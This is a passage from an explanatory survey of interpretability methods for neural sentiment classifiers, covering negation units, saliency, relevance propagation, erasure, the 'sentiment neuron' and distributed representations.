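In layer 1, the word "great" determines the neighbours, and the negation makes no visible difference. In layer 2, the neighbours are mostly phrases with a similar structure and related adjectives, though "too great" is still among them. In layer 3, they mainly share a sentiment. The neighbours of "charming results" follow much the same pattern: phrases containing "charming" or similar words in layer 1, "interesting results" and "riveting performances" in layer 2, and "perfect ingredients" and "brilliantly played" in layer 3. The grammatical similarity in layer 2 makes the superlative explanation of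 the word-swapping result somewhat more plausible.

The table doesn't show that layer 1 has lost the negation, because a list of neighbours reflects only what dominates the vector. If 195 units in a layer of 200 tracked the adjective and five tracked negation, "is great" would probably still be among the nearest phrases to "not great", yet the next layer could get the negation from those five. The higher layers also have their own vectors for the word "not", so they don't depend on layer 1 for the negation.

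The same goes for the distances in the swapping experiment, which add up the changes of all units. Each term belongs to one unit, so İrsoy and Cardie could have identified the units that respond most when "best" becomes "worst". They give only the totals, and their conclusions are about layers.

### Do a few units mark negation?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, looked at the units themselves. They used the same treebank but ignored its trees, treating every phrase as a sequence of words. They trained a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which has one LSTM that reads the words forwards and another that reads them backwards. Word vectors and hidden layers had 60 numbers each.

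For a selection of phrases, they plotted the final vector as a row of 60 coloured bars, one per unit. Intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" and "incredibly" visibly strengthened a few of the values. They describe the patterns for negation as "not as clear", but some units consistently changed from blue to red or the reverse. In the paper's introduction, they put this more strongly, calling the arrangement "surprisingly localist", with certain units marking negation and quantification.

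The plots don't establish all of this. Li and colleagues judged the patterns by eye. They didn't count how often a unit reversed across a larger set of phrases, or alter the unit to see what would happen. With 60 units and few phrases, some reversals will look consistent by chance. If each unit's sign were random for every phrase, it would differ between a phrase and its negation half the time, and an average of seven or eight of the 60 units would reverse in every one of three pairs.

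A reversal is also ambiguous even when it is reliable. "Good" is positive and "not good" is negative, so any unit that tracks sentiment will reverse between them. Four phrases are enough to tell such a unit from one that marks negation:

| | good | bad | not good | not bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit that tracks sentiment | high | low | low | in between |
| A unit that marks negation | low | low | high | high |

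The same mistake is easy to make with the invented two-unit network. Unit 1 tracks sentiment and reverses between "good" and "not good", while unit 2, which holds the negation, is zero in the vector for the whole phrase. A plot of phrase vectors would therefore suggest that unit 1 is the negation unit.

Li and colleagues also plotted two sentences with opposite sentiment. Most units were close to zero in both, and the sentences differed in only a few. The researchers suspect that 60 units are more than the task needs, which would fit with the fact that the tensor network worked best with about half as many. If only a few units are active at all, every contrast will appear in only a few units, whatever they represent.

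Researchers have since studied negation in much larger networks, mostly without looking for single units. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Both models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between word positions. The early layers move information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a single direction in the hidden vector at that position separates negated from plain phrases almost perfectly.

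In Llama, attention around layer 14 then carries a result to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next word. Zhou and colleagues interpreted this result by checking which words it made more likely. For "not gas", one such word was "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, a second language model found at least one word related to the negated phrase among the ten most promoted words in some layer from 10 to 18. This standard is lenient, since one match among up to 90 words is enough. Words related to the original concept were among the most suppressed in just over 30% of the examples.

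These results support distinguishing "the word 'not' is present" from "the phrase means solid", as in the table of four phrases. They don't show whether a few units could carry the "not" direction, because Zhou and colleagues tested the direction as a whole.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces negation in a smaller, older model to a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Switching off these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the main test sentences, but the same measure moved in the opposite direction on a second dataset. Each head outputs many numbers, so even a consistent effect would not identify an individual unit.

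### Why "not bad" ends up among the negative phrases

Li and colleagues also plotted the phrase vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, as expected. "Not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones.

Linguists have long discussed this asymmetry. "Good" is the neutral end of its scale, so asking how good a film is assumes nothing about its quality, whereas asking how bad it is suggests that it is bad. "Not good" is therefore usually criticism, while "not bad" falls short of praise. Li and colleagues infer that the network does more than apply one fixed operation for "not", since a plain reversal would have put "not bad" next to "good".

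People's ratings show an asymmetry as well. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that, on average, negation lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.926 points but raised those of negative words by only 0.791. Zhu and colleagues' best simple rule for the treebank had also used different shifts for positive and negative phrases. A network trained on such ratings could learn the asymmetry directly from the labels.

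However, a much cruder network would produce the same map if it treated "not" as a negative word and always subtracted a large enough fixed amount. "Not good" would become negative and "not bad" would become even more negative than "bad", so both would land among the negative phrases. A network that has learned how people use "not bad" should instead place it further towards the positive side than "bad", so comparing the two phrases would distinguish real negation from subtraction. Socher and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they tested negated negative sentences, and the tensor network usually passed.

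Whole clauses behaved similarly. Adding "although it had bad acting" to "I like the movie" moved the vector towards the negative region, while adding a favourable clause to "I hate the movie" hardly moved it. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence of the asymmetry.

### Saliency, and a sentence on which it fails

Plotting shows the value of a unit but not whether the network uses it. To measure the influence of single numbers, Li and colleagues borrowed a method from image research. Let e be the word vectors of a sentence and S the score that the network gives to a class. Close to that sentence, the score is roughly linear:

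S(e) ≈ wᵀe + b, with w = ∂S/∂e

The *saliency* of one input number eⱼ is |∂S/∂eⱼ|, the rate at which the score S changes when that number changes slightly. A sentence of four words with 60 numbers each has 240 saliencies, which they plotted as a grid with one row per word. The same derivative can be computed for hidden units, but on the treebank they plotted it only for the word vectors.

For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency at "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none anywhere else. "Hate" still stood out in "I hate the movie that I saw last night", but the standard recurrent network also had considerable saliency at words unrelated to the sentiment.

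The standard recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, although only the second clause had high saliency. When Li and colleagues gave it "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently classified the clause as positive. The negative classification of the full sentence must therefore have come from the first clause, even though that clause's near-zero saliency suggested that the network had forgotten it.

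Li and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation, which can be poor for a highly nonlinear network. For example, if S = tanh(3x) and x = 1, the score is 0.995 but its derivative is only about 0.03, because the curve is almost flat there. Yet setting x to zero would reduce the score to zero. Similarly, the evidence from "hate" may have pushed some units onto a flat part of the curve, where a slight change has little effect.

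Saliency has two further limits in language. It measures the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, which generally don't turn the word into another word, so it may not predict the effect of a real substitution. It is also an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish words that support the classification from words that oppose it.

### Relevance propagation as a reply

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, addressed the missing sign with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Instead of asking how the score would change, it divides the score among the inputs. The procedure starts at the output, where the chosen class has a relevance equal to its score, and works backwards. If unit j computed its value as a weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ, the share of unit i is

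Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

with a small correction that prevents division by zero. For example, if a unit has the value 3 because one input contributed 4 and another −1, and its relevance is also 3, then the inputs receive 4 and −1. The relevance of a word is the sum over the 60 numbers in its vector.

A gate in an LSTM multiplies another value by a number between 0 and 1. Arras and colleagues gave all the relevance to the other value and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate has already had its effect by making the product larger or smaller.

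They tried relevance propagation on the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released. Squared derivatives, a measure closely related to saliency, rated "thrilling" and "must-see" as fairly relevant to the class "very negative". Relevance propagation gave these words negative scores. Across all test sentences, the words with the highest derivative scores for "very positive" included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", while the top words under relevance propagation included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous".

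The scores for negation words varied with the words that followed. When the target class was "very negative", "not" and "n't" had negative relevance before "horrible" and "waste" but positive relevance before "good" and "funny". The method correctly assigns no fixed sentiment to "not".

Arras, Osman and colleagues later averaged the relevance over many phrases of the same type (*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, 2019). Here, "not", "very" and "good" stand for groups of similar words.

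| Type of phrase | Class explained | Average relevance of each word |
|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | not 2.5, good −1.4 |
| very good | very positive | very 1.1, good 4.5 |
| not very good | negative | not 2.74, very −0.34, good −2.00 |

"Very" has an effect in the same direction as "good" in both phrases that contain it. The researchers selected the phrases by the network's own predictions to keep its mistakes out of these averages. The results for individual sentences are less consistent. The network classified "never engages us" as negative but "never a must-see film" as very positive, so "never" affected its prediction in one construction and not in the other, and no fixed description of the word's effect would cover both.

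To check the scores, Arras, Montavon and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences, in order of relevance, by setting their vectors to zero. In sentences the network had classified correctly, deleting the most relevant words reduced accuracy fastest when relevance propagation had chosen them. In misclassified sentences, deleting the least relevant words should raise accuracy, because those words should be the ones pushing the network toward the wrong answer. Accuracy did rise when relevance propagation chose the words. The derivative scores did worse than random choice, because they are lowest for words with no influence.

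*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced another alternative, contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's final state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a part due to everything else. Its word scores on the treebank correlated at 0.758 with a linear model's, compared with 0.375 for derivatives. But Arras, Osman and colleagues object that the linear model ignores word order, so agreement with it can't show that a method explains how an LSTM uses context.

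### Erasing words

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses something is to remove it and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* by setting a number to zero or deleting a word. On the treebank, they erased words from the inputs of a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM.

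Let S = −log P be the loss on a sentence, where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and let S′ be the loss after the erasure. The formula for importance in the paper is the average of (S − S′)/S. Since the loss can't be negative, that value can never exceed 1, but the published tables contain scores as high as 104. The sign appears to be reversed, and the tables fit

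I = average of (S′ − S)/S

This score has no upper limit and can't fall below −1. The lowest score in the tables is −0.93. A positive score means the erasure made the prediction worse, and a negative score means the prediction improved. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky interpret the results the same way.

"Masterpiece" scored highest for the bidirectional LSTM, at 104. It scored 32 for the ordinary LSTM and 3.3 for the standard recurrent network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that LSTMs, especially bidirectional ones, are more sensitive to words that express sentiment, presumably because of their gates.

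Part of the difference could come from the formula, because dividing by S inflates the score whenever the network was already confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 99% to 35%, the word's importance is more than 100. If the probability falls from 60% to 35%, it is only about 1.1. A more confident network would therefore produce much larger scores than a less confident one, even if the erasures left both with the same probabilities.

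Words with negative scores apparently pushed the network away from the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", labelled "very positive", "bonehead" scored −0.82 for the bidirectional LSTM. Erasing it removed 82% of the loss, which would raise the probability of the correct label from, say, 10% to 66%. Other examples include "shame" in a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame", "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this", and "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky group these failures by cause, such as a sentiment word that describes the plot, or one whose context reverses its usual effect.

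But an improved prediction doesn't always mean that the network misread the word. "The smartest comedy of the summer" is higher praise than the original, and a human reader would also find it easier to grade. The list also contains "not", with a score of −0.74, from a very positive review that calls a film good but "not a classic". Without "not", the review calls the film a classic. The score compares two sentences with different meanings, so it measures the effect of that particular change, not a property of the word alone.

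Arras, Osman and colleagues found another problem with erasure by testing it on a task whose answer they knew. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to subtract one number in a sequence from another. Erasing each input in turn should have shown that only those two numbers mattered, but on average the two received 25% of the total importance. Relevance propagation gave them 99%. On an addition task, erasure worked almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the networks had always seen two relevant numbers during training and responded unpredictably when one was missing. Erasing a word can likewise leave a sentence unlike any in the training data, the same concern that led İrsoy and Cardie to avoid noise.

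Erasing one word at a time can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review says a hotel room was "filthy" and "disgusting", either word may be enough for a negative grade, so removing just one would change little. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision. Trying every combination would take too long, so they trained a second network to choose the words and rewarded it more for removing fewer. They tested this on hotel reviews instead of the treebank, and the second network often picked out phrases about the relevant aspect, such as the location or the service.

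### Word frequency in the tagging experiments

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did erase single numbers, but in other networks and for other tasks. These networks received words as 50-number vectors that GloVe and word2vec had produced from large text collections. The tasks, none of which involved sentences from the treebank, included identifying parts of speech, names, prefixes and suffixes; predicting how common a word is; and classifying the sentiment of isolated words.

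With GloVe vectors, dimension 31 mattered far more than the others in almost every task. Word frequency accounted for 55% of the variance in its magnitude (R² = 0.55). When the researchers removed this dimension and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. It also tracked frequency, though less closely (R² = 0.27). Importance spread over most of the remaining dimensions only after they removed both.

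The retrained networks did about as well as before. Accuracy on parts of speech was 91.2% with all dimensions, 91.5% without dimension 31 and 91.4% without either dimension. The error in predicting frequency rose somewhat, from 0.349 to 0.413. So the original networks relied heavily on dimension 31, but other dimensions contained enough information for the retrained networks to perform nearly as well. Erasing a dimension from a trained network can therefore show that the network uses it even if the task can be learned without it, as retraining showed here.

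A researcher who had studied only the part-of-speech task might have called dimension 31 a grammar unit. Very common words are often articles, prepositions and pronouns, so word frequency carries some grammatical information. Frequency can also be confused with sentiment, since a word such as "lackadaisical" is rarer than "good" as well as different in tone. Comparing words of similar frequency would reduce this risk, just as comparing phrases of equal length does for units that might track length.

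The word2vec vectors had no dimension closely associated with frequency. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky think this is because word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training. The confound can therefore come from how the word vectors were trained rather than from the network that uses them.

They also erased hidden units in the part-of-speech network. In its higher layers, importance was spread more evenly across units, and removing any one unit did less damage. If that also held for sentiment networks, a search for a single negation unit near the output would probably fail. But their published treebank results cover only words, so this remains a guess.

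### What each method can say about a unit

The invented two-unit network makes the differences between the methods easy to see, because its workings are known. For "not good", its unit 1 is tanh(l₁ + r₁ − 2·l₂·r₁ − 0.6·l₂) = −0.89, where l is "not" and r is "good". Saliency and erasure then give the following influence of each number on the result:

| | Value | Saliency | Change when erased |
|---|---|---|---|
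| Unit 1 of "not" | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Unit 2 of "not" | 1 | 0.48 | 1.55 |
| Unit 1 of "good" | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Unit 2 of "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods correctly rank unit 2 of "not" first. But unit 1 of "not" is zero and contributes nothing to this phrase, yet it has the same saliency as unit 1 of "good". This is because saliency measures only how much the result would change if the unit changed. Erasure gives unit 1 of "not" no importance, but it would do the same for any unit that is zero, even one whose zero carries information.

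To apply relevance propagation here, the researcher must decide how to assign the product of two words' contributions. The sum inside tanh is −1.4, made up of 0.8 from "good", −0.6 from "not", and −1.6 from their product. If the product counts towards "good", the shares are −0.8 for "good" and −0.6 for "not". If it counts towards "not", they are 0.8 and −2.2. Whether "good" supports or opposes the negative result therefore depends on the researcher's rule. In an LSTM, the distinction between the gate and the signal it controls offers a natural way to choose, but the tensor network multiplies ordinary units, which have no such distinction. The rule matters a great deal even for LSTMs. Arras, Osman and colleagues compared four rules, and only the one that assigns no relevance to the gate passed the subtraction test.

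The methods provide different kinds of evidence for naming a unit. Plotting the unit's values, or swapping words and recording the change in that unit alone, shows what it responds to. Saliency shows whether a slight change in the unit would affect the output for a given sentence, and relevance propagation estimates the unit's share of the score under a particular rule. Erasure comes closest to showing that the network uses the unit, as long as zero isn't an unusual value for it. None of these methods produces a name, and a high importance score fits many names, as dimension 31 shows.

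Showing that a few units mark negation would require both kinds of evidence. The units would have to respond alike to "not good" and "not bad", including in phrases not used to select them. Erasing them would also have to make the network grade negated phrases less accurately while leaving its grades for "good" and "bad" largely intact. Li and colleagues had the networks and labelled phrases to run this test, but they published only the plots.

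## The sentiment neuron: one unit that seemed to have a clear meaning

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units had high values in favourable reviews and low values in unfavourable ones, although the training used no sentiment labels. This unit became known as the sentiment neuron. Unlike any hidden unit in the studies of the treebank networks, it was both named and tested.

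### How a sparse classifier singled out the unit

The network is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the LSTM in which each character has more influence on how the network updates its state. It reads text one byte at a time (a byte is one character in plain English) and outputs a probability for every possible next byte. Training took about a month and made one pass through 82 million reviews, or 38 billion bytes.

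To see whether the network had learned anything about sentiment, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the value of every unit after the last character, squashed to the range from −1 to 1. They then fitted a simple classifier to these values:

P(positive) = σ(Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢ is its weight in the classifier, and σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting left the network unchanged and minimised the classification error plus a penalty, λΣᵢ|wᵢ|, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

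The classifier reached 91.8% accuracy on the two-class version of the Stanford treebank, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

The penalty is good at finding such a unit but can hide others like it. Suppose units A and B both track sentiment perfectly, but A ranges from −1 to 1 and B only from −0.5 to 0.5. A weight of 2 on A has the same effect as a weight of 4 on B but incurs a smaller penalty, so B gets a weight of zero. A large weight on A therefore shows that A provides the information at the smallest penalty, but B may contain all of it too.

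### Its accuracy and its trace through a review

On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the unit's final values form two clearly separated groups, one for each sentiment. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that a single number holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. These results are strong evidence that the unit's value predicts sentiment, but they don't show whether the network uses the unit for anything.

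They also coloured each character of a review by the unit's value at that point. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" move it sharply. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, even though "in the film" expresses no sentiment. So the unit doesn't just add up the sentiment of each word as it arrives. But the six published traces were drawn at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so they probably make the unit's meaning look clearer than it is, as top activators do.

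A similar unit has turned up in other training runs. For *concept neurons*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Carvalho trained an ordinary LSTM with 2,048 units on about 65 million of the reviews. One unit's weight in the classifier again stood out, and that unit alone scored 80% on the treebank, compared with 84.8% for all units. Its sign was reversed, with low values for praise, but this doesn't matter because flipping a unit's sign and adjusting its weights to match leaves the network's output unchanged.

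Carvalho also lists sentences that the unit misclassified, including "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like old-fashioned swashbuckling", which is praise. The word "nothing" may well have caused the error. The list is short, but it suggests that the unit can still misclassify a sentence when the context reverses a word's usual effect.

Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA also retrained the full-sized network. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), they cut the training time to about four hours and still got 90.1% on the treebank and 90.4% on IMDB. They report results only for all the units together, so these figures confirm that the network learns about sentiment but don't show whether one unit stands out.

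### Fixing the unit while the network writes

A network that predicts the next character can also generate text by picking a character according to its predictions, feeding it back in as input, and repeating. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way, setting the sentiment neuron to 1 at every step for some reviews and to −1 for others.

With the unit fixed at 1, the samples include "Best hammock ever!" With the unit fixed at −1, one sample ends "A waste of time and money." This is the only one of their experiments that tests whether the network uses the unit. It appears to, because changing this one number out of 4,096 changed what the network wrote, which could not have happened if the unit merely varied along with sentiment.

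The control is far from complete. Three of the five published negative samples open with praise, such as "Great little item". Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive sentences, but they don't count how often the samples had the intended sentiment.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, counted how often a retrained network of the same kind preserved a review's sentiment. They gave it 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp as starting texts, and had it write 20 new reviews from each. They used a separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

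| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Network left alone | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment neuron fixed to match the original | 70.7% | 70.1% |

The standard errors are about one point, so the gain on Amazon reviews is real, but fixing the unit made no measurable difference on Yelp reviews. The effect is much weaker than the published samples suggest. The test isn't ideal for measuring the unit's influence, because the starting text already pointed the network towards the right sentiment. A more revealing test would start with a favourable review, fix the unit at the negative end, and count how often the generated text turns negative.

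### Removing the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment neuron matters. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released and four datasets: the treebank, short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, short customer reviews from Amazon, and the long IMDB reviews. They split each dataset into 70% for training the classifier, 10% for choosing its settings and 20% for testing. For each dataset they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. The figures are percentages of test texts classified correctly.

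| | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.11 points on the treebank. The treebank's test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the gain is about two sentences and could easily be chance. This makes it weak evidence for Donnelly and Roegiest's inference that the unit can hinder classification. The results give much better support for the conclusion that removing the unit hardly affects accuracy.

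On the three datasets of short texts, the unit alone scores about three points lower than all the units together, but on IMDB the gap is only 0.8 points. Radford and colleagues based their "almost all" on IMDB, where the gap is smallest.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on the treebank. The sentiment neuron's score fell in the lower tail of the results, so 100 random units usually did better. They also removed units cumulatively, starting with those with the highest weights in the classifier. Accuracy fell to the sentiment neuron's level only when about 100 units remained. When they tried every unit alone, a few came close to the sentiment neuron, many were little use, and the unit whose removal helped most was barely better than chance.

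### Why a predictive unit can be dispensable

A hundred mediocre units can match one good one because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each unit's value is a small shift toward the correct sentiment plus random noise that is independent across units. A unit with signal-to-noise ratio r is right with probability Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the sum of n such units is right with probability Φ(r√n).

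A unit that is right 55% of the time has r ≈ 0.126. For 100 such units, r√n ≈ 1.26 and the combined accuracy is about 90%, slightly more than the 88.5% that the sentiment neuron reached on the treebank. So random sets of 100 can outperform it even if most of their units are nearly useless alone. In the real network, the units must share much of their noise, since otherwise all 4,096 together would be almost perfectly accurate.

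Redundancy is also hard to avoid in a recurrent network. At every character, the network computes each unit's new value from the whole previous state, so the sentiment neuron's value halfway through a review can affect thousands of other units by the end. Donnelly and Roegiest removed only its final value, and only from the classifier, so those effects remained. Even if the network tracked sentiment only in the sentiment neuron, a classifier might still be able to detect it from the other 4,095 units.

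For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the network's predictions depend on the unit. Imagine that A and B are exact copies and that the predictions depend on A alone. A classifier trained without A loses nothing, because it can use B, but setting A to zero in the running network would remove sentiment from all the text it generates. If the predictions depended on B alone, setting A to zero would change nothing, yet the classifier would give the same result.

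Distinguishing these cases requires erasing units inside the running network at every character and counting what changes. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest did this. A later experiment on emotion in a large language model, reported in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), did erase units while the model was running, but only at the last position of the input. Setting the two to four highest-ranked units in each layer to zero sharply reduced a score for the intended emotion, and erasing up to 128 per layer had little further effect. Redundancy evidently didn't prevent the drop, but the score measures how far the model's internal state points in an "emotion" direction, so the result doesn't show how much the text would change.

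### What one added word does

Donnelly and Roegiest also suspected that the values at the end of a text depend too much on its last few words. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text and ran the classifier on all the units again.

| | Nothing added | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 |
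| Amazon | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 |
| IMDB, one word | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |

Adding one word is enough to ruin the classification of a short text, and adding ten does the same to the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. When the classifier used each unit's average over the whole text, the added words never lowered its accuracy by more than about three points. But even before any words were added, this version was less accurate on the three short-text datasets, with 88.03% on the treebank.

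Some of the damage may not be error, because a person who reads a one-line rave followed by "Terrible" might also be unsure what the reviewer thought. This explanation is weaker for a long review with ten words added.

The test covers all the units, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron. But Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and it presumably moves with the last word as well. "The sentiment of the most recent text" is then a more accurate name than "the sentiment of the review". It also fits the network's task better, because the tone of the current sentence is probably more useful for predicting the next character than the reviewer's overall verdict.

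### How much of the original claim survives

Donnelly and Roegiest have refuted the claim that the network keeps its information about sentiment in only one unit. Radford and colleagues can still be defended if they are read as making a weaker claim, that the unit alone contains nearly everything about sentiment that a classifier could get from the full state. This can be true even if other units contain copies of the information. The weaker claim holds well for long reviews but less well for short ones. On the treebank, using the unit alone lowers accuracy by three points, which means over a third more errors.

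The generation experiment is the best defence of the sentiment neuron, because it showed that overwriting the unit changes the text, and results about classifiers can't overturn that, however many other units carry sentiment. It would be more convincing if Radford and colleagues had also reported what happens when a different unit is set to an extreme value. If sentiment is as widespread as the random draws suggest, overwriting other units might also change the tone. So there is reasonably good evidence that the network uses this unit, but little evidence that the unit has a special role in the network's writing.

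Something does seem to favour a single unit, since one stood out again in Carvalho's network and in Donnelly and Roegiest's own retrained copy. Radford and colleagues call the reason an open question but offer two suggestions. Sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review, so the network has good reason to track it. The way an LSTM stores information may then encourage it to use one unit. The state of unit i at step t is

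cᵢ(t) = fᵢ(t)·cᵢ(t−1) + iᵢ(t)·gᵢ(t)

where the gate fᵢ controls how much of the old value to keep and iᵢ how much of the new value gᵢ to add. Each unit's old value carries over directly only to the same unit. The network can therefore hold a quantity steady over hundreds of characters by keeping one gate open, whereas a quantity spread over many units needs many gates to stay in step. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise similar networks with and without such gates, at least not in the studies of the sentiment neuron described here.

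Transformers don't have these gated memory cells, and work on sentiment in transformers has mostly looked at directions. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), for example, removing one direction from three language models lowered sentiment accuracy by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Researchers still study single units, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the units in some transformer layers describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding directions. A sparse description involves few units at a time, but those units needn't have meanings as easy to name as "sentiment".

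## Sentiment carried by many units together

Interpreting single units makes sense only if they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found evidence that they are not in image networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, the images that activated a unit most shared features such as a rounded lower stroke. The researchers then chose a random direction v and found the images with the highest v·h, a randomly weighted sum of all the units in the layer. Those images also shared strokes. A larger network, AlexNet, gave similar results on photographs, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the layer as a whole contains the meaning.

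But they judged small sets of top-activating images by eye. If a layer places similar images close together, as trained layers usually do, the images at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) used a stricter measure, the overlap between the parts of an image that activate a unit and the parts that show a given concept. By this measure, randomly rotating AlexNet's units, which turns each one into a mixture of many units, made them significantly less interpretable.

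### Changes that leave every prediction the same

The objection also applies to networks that read text. If we replace a hidden vector h with Qh, where Q is any invertible matrix, and multiply the next layer's weights by Q⁻¹, the predictions stay the same. There seems to be no reason, then, to prefer the original units to the mixtures in Qh. One reply is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each original unit separately, which distinguishes those units from the mixtures.

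The standard recursive network, p = tanh(W[l;r]) with class scores Wₛp, is simple enough to check this reply. Suppose every vector h in the network becomes Qh, including the word vectors. For the result to be a network of the same form, it needs weights W′ such that

tanh(W′[Ql;Qr]) = Q·tanh(W[l;r])

for all children l and r. If Q·tanh(z) = tanh(Qz) for every z, then W′ = QWD⁻¹ works, where D is the table that applies Q to each child. Changing the classifier to WₛQ⁻¹ then restores the original scores.

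Two kinds of Q have this property: those that reorder the units, because tanh acts identically on every unit, and those that flip the signs of some units, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The tensor network has the same symmetries, since V can absorb these changes as well.

A general rotation doesn't work. If two units both have the value 0.96, rotating them by 45 degrees gives one new value of (0.96 + 0.96)/√2 = 1.36. But tanh never exceeds 1, so no choice of W′ can produce that value. Any rotation that mixes units has this problem. The squared weights in each row of Q add up to 1, so if a row has several nonzero weights, their absolute values add up to more than 1.

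The reply is therefore correct, but the units are special only to the extent that tanh is nonlinear. Tanh is almost linear for small values (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so rotating a network whose activations all stay small would barely change its predictions.

Because of the sign symmetry, a unit's top activators depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. In the invented two-unit network, "not" is the top activator of unit 2, but flipping the unit's sign everywhere puts "very" at the top without changing the network's predictions. A researcher would probably call the unit "negation" in one network and "intensifier" in the other. Interpreting a tanh unit therefore requires looking at both ends of its range.

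A unit that replaces negative values with zero has a fixed sign, because max(0, −z) isn't −max(0, z), but its scale is arbitrary. Doubling all the weights into the unit, along with its offset, and halving all the weights out of it changes no prediction. İrsoy and Cardie's word-swapping experiment added up the absolute changes of such units, so rescaling a few of them would change the distances but not the predictions.

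### A line through the hidden states

A network can also represent something simple without a unit dedicated to it. Suppose s is the running sentiment of a restaurant review, and t is positive when the text is about food and negative when it is about service. If unit 1 is s + t and unit 2 is s − t, praise for the food will activate unit 1 most strongly, and praise for the service will activate unit 2 most strongly. Each unit mixes sentiment with topic, but their average is exactly s.

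In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found something like this in real networks. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford treebank. The values of single units looked hard to interpret when plotted over time. But in an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. As the network read a review, its state moved from the middle towards a positive or a negative end.

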